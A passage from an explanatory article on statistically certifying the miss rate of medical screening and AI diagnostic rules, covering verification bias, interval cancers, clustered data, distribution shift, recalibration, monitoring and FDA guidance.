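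Even the corrected figure is rough, because it depends on two students. The one-sided 95% upper bound on the frequency of scoliosis among the negatives is 2.1%, or about 100 students, which would put the miss rate near 39%. To show with 95% confidence that the program missed at most 5% of the cases in this group, the researchers would have had to X-ray about 1,370 of the negatives and find no scoliosis. Almost all of the children exposed to that radiation would be healthy.

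The correction works here because the researchers chose the 300 students at random. In ordinary care, a doctor may order the reference test for a cleared patient because something still looks wrong. But the standard corrections that Arifin and Yusof compare assume that, among patients with the same test result, the decision to order that reference test does not depend on whether the patient has the disease.

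*An effective screening tool for uncovering degenerative cervical myelopathy* applied one of these corrections in a study of 200 patients, some of whom had damage from compression of the spinal cord in the neck. About 83% of those who screened positive had an MRI scan, but only 20% of those who screened negative did. The corrected sensitivity was 87.4%, with a 95% interval from 67.1% to 100%. If doctors had mainly scanned the patients who looked ill among those who screened negative, the correction would overstate the number of missed cases.

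Many studies have no verified negatives. *Integration of AI-driven ultrasound and molecular testing*, a review of tests for thyroid nodules, reports that verification bias was the most common source of bias in the studies it covers. Pathologists had generally examined only the nodules that surgeons removed.

### What follow-up reveals in breast screening

A breast screening program can't biopsy every woman with a normal mammogram, so it has to wait and see who develops cancer. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a Swedish trial that did this for about 106,000 women, randomly assigned to AI-supported screening or to standard reading by two radiologists. In the AI group, software assigned each examination to one or two radiologists and marked suspicious areas for them.

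The trial counted interval cancers, which are cancers not detected at screening but diagnosed before the next screening round or within two years of the last one. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the standard group. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* gives the size of each group, so the number of cancers can be calculated.

| | AI-supported | Standard |
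|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening (calculated) | about 338 | about 262 |
| Interval cancers (calculated) | about 82 | about 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Miss rate | 19.5% | 26.2% |

Without the follow-up, both groups would have appeared to have 100% sensitivity, because the only known cancers would have been those that screening found.

Two years of follow-up probably still left some cancers undiscovered. Random assignment should give the two groups similar numbers of cancers, but doctors diagnosed about 65 more in the AI group. Chance could explain part of this difference, but the rest is probably cancers in the standard group that nobody had yet diagnosed. If that group really had about 420 cancers, standard screening missed about 37% of them instead of 26%. Some of the extra cancers might never have caused symptoms, so 37% is not an estimate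 of harmful misses.

Using follow-up to identify misses can also overcount them, because some interval cancers start growing only after screening. Treating these women as diseased at screening is the safer kind of label error.

A rule calibrated only on cancers found at screening can exceed its miss-rate limit when interval cancers are included. *Artificial intelligence in BreastScreen Norway* tested software that scores each examination from 1 to 10, using 949 cancers found at screening and 305 interval cancers. Suppose a screening program decided in advance to clear every examination with a score of 7 or lower. It would miss 26 of the 949 cancers found at screening, which gives an exact upper bound of 3.8% on the miss rate, below a 5% limit. But it would also miss 109 of the 305 interval cancers, which brings the miss rate across all 1,254 cancers to 10.8%.

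### Many samples from few patients

Images, samples or alarms from the same patient are not independent. If one of a patient's images is difficult for the model, the others probably are too. The intensive-care alarm recordings also had this problem.

*PathoSafe* (He, Hou and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of dependence among calibration examples, using software that classifies single blood cells as infected with malaria or not. The researchers added noise and blur to the images, repaired them with a small restoration program, and calculated an upper bound on the share of cells that the software still misclassified. The bound is on the overall error rate, not the miss rate, but a miss-rate certificate relies on independence in the same way. The calibration set had 3,605 cells from only 30 slides.

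| Unit of calibration | Number of units | 95% upper bound on the error rate | New splits in which the bound held |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cell | 3,605 | 5.4% | 40 of 200 |
| Slide | 30 | 25.2% | 200 of 200 |

In the second row, each slide's average error counts as a single observation, and the bound is almost five times as high as the cell-level bound. Without any restoration, the software misclassified 23.9% of the degraded cells, so restoration was worth certifying only if the bound fell below that figure. The cell-level bound was well below it, but the slide-level bound was too high, averaging 26.6% over three training runs.

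He and colleagues calculate that 38 slides would have been enough at the same average error. Other finite-sample bounds were looser still. Resampling whole slides gave an apparent bound of 9.8%, but that method needs many slides to be accurate, and 30 are too few. The 200 splits all reuse the same 30 slides, so they are not independent tests. The 23.9% estimate also varied widely between training runs, so 38 is a rough figure.

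Survey statisticians describe the loss of information with the design effect. If n cases come in clusters of average size m, the effective sample size is about

n / ( 1 + (m − 1)ρ ),

where ρ is the correlation between cases in the same cluster. It is 0 if they are no more alike than cases from different clusters, and 1 if they always share the same outcome. He and colleagues do not estimate ρ, but if it were 0.1, their 3,605 cells would be worth about 280 independent ones.

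The same formula applies to patients from the same hospital. Suppose there are 200 diseased patients, 20 from each of ten hospitals, and ρ is 0.05. They count as about 103 independent patients, so a rule with a 5% limit is allowed only one miss instead of four. The effective sample size is an approximation, so using it in the binomial formula no longer gives an exact guarantee.

When the clusters are patients, the hospital can give each patient a single score and count that patient once, much as *TRUST* does with breast examinations. Clustering by hospital is harder to deal with, but it matters only if the certificate is meant to cover hospitals that didn't supply calibration data. Suppose a manufacturer wants a guarantee for a randomly chosen new hospital and assumes nothing about how alike patients at one hospital are. It then needs data from at least 59 hospitals to certify a 5% limit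 on the miss rate with 95% confidence, because the rule might miss everyone at one hospital in twenty.

*Distribution-free inference with hierarchical data* (2023) offers an average guarantee for data of this kind. It assumes that the groups are exchangeable and that the cases within each group are exchangeable. For hospitals, the first assumption means that the new hospital must not differ systematically from those in the calibration data. A manufacturer that calibrates at ten university hospitals and sells to rural clinics would violate this condition.

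### Which changes in the patients matter

If only prevalence changes, the miss rate stays the same, so a guarantee on the miss rate needs no correction. *PAC Prediction Sets Under Label Shift* (2023) develops the correction needed for guarantees that average over all patients.

The guarantee can break when the mix of severe and mild cases changes, even if the disease is equally common. Suppose a rule misses 1% of severe cases and 13% of mild ones. Its miss rate is 5% at a hospital where two-thirds of the diseased patients have severe disease, but 9% at a clinic where only one-third do.

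Prevalence and severity often change together, because a clinic that sees less disease also tends to see it at an earlier stage. A large difference in prevalence is harmless by itself, but it is a warning sign that severity may have changed too. Similarly, if family doctors start sending obvious cases straight to a specialist, the remaining diseased patients will be harder for the rule to recognize.

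New equipment can change the scores of identical patients. If a new laboratory analyzer lowers every score by a fifth of a standard deviation, the miss rate in the bell-curve example rises from 5% to 7.4%. If it lowers them by half a standard deviation, the miss rate rises to 12.6%. *Uncertainty Quantification Is Indispensable for Reliable Connectome-Based Graph Learning* (2026) gives differences in magnet strength and in manufacturers' scanning software as reasons why brain-imaging data from several centers are not exchangeable.

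Adhikary, Chabi and Mastmeyer (2026), in *Bound-Aware Per-Organ Recall Risk Control for Multi-Organ CT Segmentation*, tested how well certified thresholds transfer between groups of patients. Their software outlines 12 organs on CT scans. They set a threshold for each organ so that, with 90% confidence, the software would miss at most 10% of the organ's volume on average. On held-out scans from the original collection, every organ stayed within the 10% limit in at least 95% of the splits of the data.

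On 163 scans of cancer patients from another collection, the missed share exceeded the 10% limit for seven of the 12 organs. For the duodenum, it rose from 6% to 30%. Two other organs stayed within the limit only because their threshold was zero, which marks the entire scan as part of the organ. The error rate was nearly the same in patients with and without removed organs, so surgery does not seem to explain the failures. Scanner settings might explain them, but the data did not include those settings.

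When Adhikary and colleagues calibrated on 59 scans instead of about 236, the typical number of organs over the limit fell from seven to two. A smaller calibration set requires a lower threshold, and the extra margin happened to offset much of the change in patients. But that margin is meant to cover sampling error, and nothing ensures that it is large enough for a different hospital.

### The pancreatic cancer study

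*A Generalizable and Interpretable Framework for Molecular Subtype Classification* (Yasar, Yagin and colleagues, 2026) uses gene activity to sort pancreatic tumors into two subtypes that respond differently to chemotherapy. Everyone in the study had cancer, so leaving the true subtype off a patient's list of possible subtypes is only loosely comparable to a miss. The study trained and calibrated its classifier on one collection of 140 tumors and tested it on another of 150.

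In the new collection, the model could still order a tumor of each subtype correctly about 94% of the time. But the four conformal methods, which aimed to include the true subtype for 95% of tumors, fell short. One included it for only 78.0% of tumors, and the other three for 84.7% to 85.3%. A hospital that checked only how well the model ranks patients would have missed this shortfall.

Yasar and colleagues attribute the shortfall to differences between the collections, but the calibration set probably contributed. It included only nine tumors of the rarer subtype, and calibrating a subtype separately at the 5% level requires at least 19. If the cut-off is the highest of nine misfit scores, coverage for that subtype averages only 90%, even if the population does not change. Conformal risk control pools the subtypes and applies the small-sample correction, but it still reached only 85.3%,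 so the collections probably did differ.

Recalibrating on 37 tumors from the second collection, without retraining the model, raised coverage to an average of 98.4% over 20 random splits. But this required referring about 61% of tumors to an expert because the method could not narrow them to one subtype. With a 90% target, conformal risk control reached 91.5% and referred 26%.

### Reweighting the calibration patients

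A hospital without enough diseased patients of its own can try to make another hospital's patients resemble them. Each calibration patient receives a weight

w(x) = (frequency of findings x at the new hospital) / (frequency of x at the calibration hospital).

If older patients are three times as common at the new hospital, each older calibration patient counts three times. The estimated miss rate at the new hospital is the total weight of the diseased patients the rule misses, divided by the total weight of all diseased patients. Calculating the weights requires the findings of patients at the new hospital, but not their diagnoses.

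*PAC Prediction Sets Under Covariate Shift* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2021) uses rejection sampling because the exact bound doesn't apply to weighted misses. The method keeps each calibration case with probability w(x)/b, where b is the largest possible weight. The remaining cases are an independent sample from the new population, so the exact bound applies again. On average, m/b of the m calibration cases remain. The paper limits the error over all patients, but the method also works for the miss rate if the hospital applies the bound to the diseased patients who remain.

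Suppose 20% of patients at the calibration hospital and 60% at the new one are over 75, and the disease is equally common at all ages. Patients over 75 then have a weight of 3 and younger patients a weight of 0.5. From 200 diseased patients, the method keeps all 40 of the older ones and about 27 of the 160 younger ones. With about 67 patients left, the method can certify a 5% limit on the miss rate only if the rule misses none of them, whereas with all 200 the rule could miss up to four. If the largest weight were 4, only about 50 patients would remain, too few to certify the limit even with no misses.

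Reweighting also requires assumptions beyond those of the original certificate. The main one, called covariate shift, is that patients with the same findings have the same probability of disease at both hospitals. A new scanner violates it if the same image values correspond to different tissue. The calibration data must also include every type of patient the new hospital sees, since no weight can represent an absent group. Finally, the hospital has to estimate the weights. Park and colleagues allow for estimation error by using a range for each weight and guarding against the worst combination, but calculating valid ranges requires a further assumption that the distributions are smooth.

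The first assumption is impossible to check without diagnoses from the new hospital. In the pancreatic study, reweighting left one method's coverage unchanged at 84.7%. The findings had changed little between the two collections, and a classifier using the genes that define the subtypes could barely distinguish which collection a tumor came from. The labels may have been less stable, and reweighting cannot correct for a change in what a label means. A second established method for assigning subtypes agreed with the labels for 79% of tumors in the first collection and 71% in the second.

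### Recalibrating on local patients

Recalibrating on the new hospital's own diseased patients avoids all of these extra assumptions and changes only the threshold, not the model. It requires the usual minimum of 59 diseased patients with reliable diagnoses for a 5% limit on the miss rate with 95% confidence.

Adhikary and colleagues needed fewer cases because their limit was 10% and their confidence 90%, which requires at least 22. With 25 local scans, a betting-based bound certified useful thresholds for six of the 12 organs, and all six stayed within the limit in each of 200 random draws. The Hoeffding-Bentkus bound needed 30 to 40 scans for the same organs. For the other six organs, the certified thresholds marked so much surrounding tissue that they were useless. All the local scans came from one site, so the experiment does not show how long such a threshold would remain valid or whether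 it would work at another hospital.

Even a small change from the calibration data can break a guarantee. Outside medicine, Brom and Weigang calibrated a commercial decision model on English text to be 95% accurate on the cases it decided alone. The guarantee held in only 8 of 51 other language settings.

### Misses surface late

Patients, equipment and treatment also change at the hospital where the rule was calibrated, so the guarantee can stop holding. Counting misses after deployment can reveal this, but only slowly. The hospital learns of a false alarm as soon as the reference test comes back negative, but it learns of a miss only when the patient returns with symptoms, and some patients go to a different hospital.

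Suppose a hospital sees 100 diseased patients a year and its rule misses 10% of them, when the limit is 5%. Each missed case is discovered at a random time within the following two years. At the end of the first year, the hospital knows of the 90 cases the rule caught but, on average, only 2.5 of the 10 it missed. The miss rate therefore appears to be about 2.7%, which is below the limit.

The hospital can avoid this error by counting only patients whose two years of follow-up are over, but its estimate then describes the rule's performance two or more years ago. Giving the reference test to a random sample of cleared patients provides current information, but it requires testing many healthy people.

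Some hospitals may prefer to monitor scores, which are available immediately. The textbook by Angelopoulos and colleagues includes methods for testing exchangeability as data arrive, which could detect that recent patients differ from the calibration patients. Such a test can raise an alarm over a harmless change, such as a rise in prevalence, and can miss a dangerous drop in diseased patients' scores. At 1% prevalence, these patients contribute only one score in a hundred, so even a sharp drop could have little effect on the overall distribution.

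### Sequential monitoring

The betting method for certifying a rule as patients arrive also works for monitoring if the gambler bets on misses. Each diseased patient then multiplies the wealth, which again starts at 1, by

1 + μ(L − α),

where L is still 1 for a miss and 0 otherwise. The hospital raises an alarm if the wealth reaches 20, which has a chance of at most 5% as long as the true miss rate is at most α.

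With α = 5% and μ = 1.05, each miss doubles the wealth and each diseased patient the rule catches reduces it by about 5%. The alarm comes after about 35 diseased patients on average if the miss rate is 20% from the start of monitoring, and after about 160 if it is 10%. At a prevalence of 1%, 160 diseased patients correspond to about 16,000 patients in total, and the hospital will have treated many of them under a rule that misses disease twice as often as it should.

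A long period of good results makes the method even slower. After 200 diseased patients with five misses, the wealth is below one thousandth, and a sudden deterioration would have to cause many extra misses to raise it again. The hospital can restart the bet at fixed intervals, such as once a year, and divide its 5% chance of a false alarm among the restarts. The absence of an alarm never counts as a new certificate, because there may have been too few diseased patients to tell.

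### Recertification

A hospital can recalibrate the threshold on a schedule, and whenever it changes a scanner, a laboratory test or a referral policy, rather than waiting for an alarm. Brom and Weigang compared several responses to gradual change in their automated decision software. Where the change made the model worse, setting a new certified threshold in every time window kept the accuracy guarantee most often. A scheme for deciding when to retrain the model did not meet the success criterion they had set in advance. The data were not clinical, and Brom and Weigang describe the recalibration result as exploratory.

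Each new certificate has its own chance of failure. With ten yearly certificates at 95% confidence, the chance that at least one of the ten thresholds has a miss rate above the limit can be as high as 40%. To have 95% confidence in all ten together, a hospital needs a δ of 0.5% for each, which raises the minimum number of diseased patients per year from 59 to 104. A hospital that sees fewer has to recertify less often or accept a higher miss rate or lower confidence.

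Using the rule also biases the data for the next certificate. Before the hospital adopted it, doctors may have given the reference test to nearly everyone. Afterwards, patients whom the rule clears don't get the test, so the new calibration set consists mostly of cases that the rule caught. If the hospital recalibrates on these, the miss rate will appear close to zero and the procedure will raise the threshold, leaving even fewer low-scoring cases in the next calibration set. To prevent this, the hospital has to keep testing a random share of cleared patients or follow all of them long enough for missed disease to appear.

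### What the FDA has asked for

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates many of these rules as medical devices. Its January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled device software recommends that manufacturers validate a device on data independent of the training data and representative of the intended patients, and report results for relevant subgroups. It also discusses plans for monitoring performance once the device is in use.

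Guidance that the FDA finalized in December 2024 covers predetermined change control plans, in which a manufacturer describes future modifications to a device and the tests each must pass. Once the FDA authorizes the plan, the manufacturer can make those modifications without a new submission. A scheduled recalibration of the threshold, with a fixed α, δ and minimum number of diseased patients, would fit this format well. Neither document requires a distribution-free certificate, and manufacturers should check for later versions of both.
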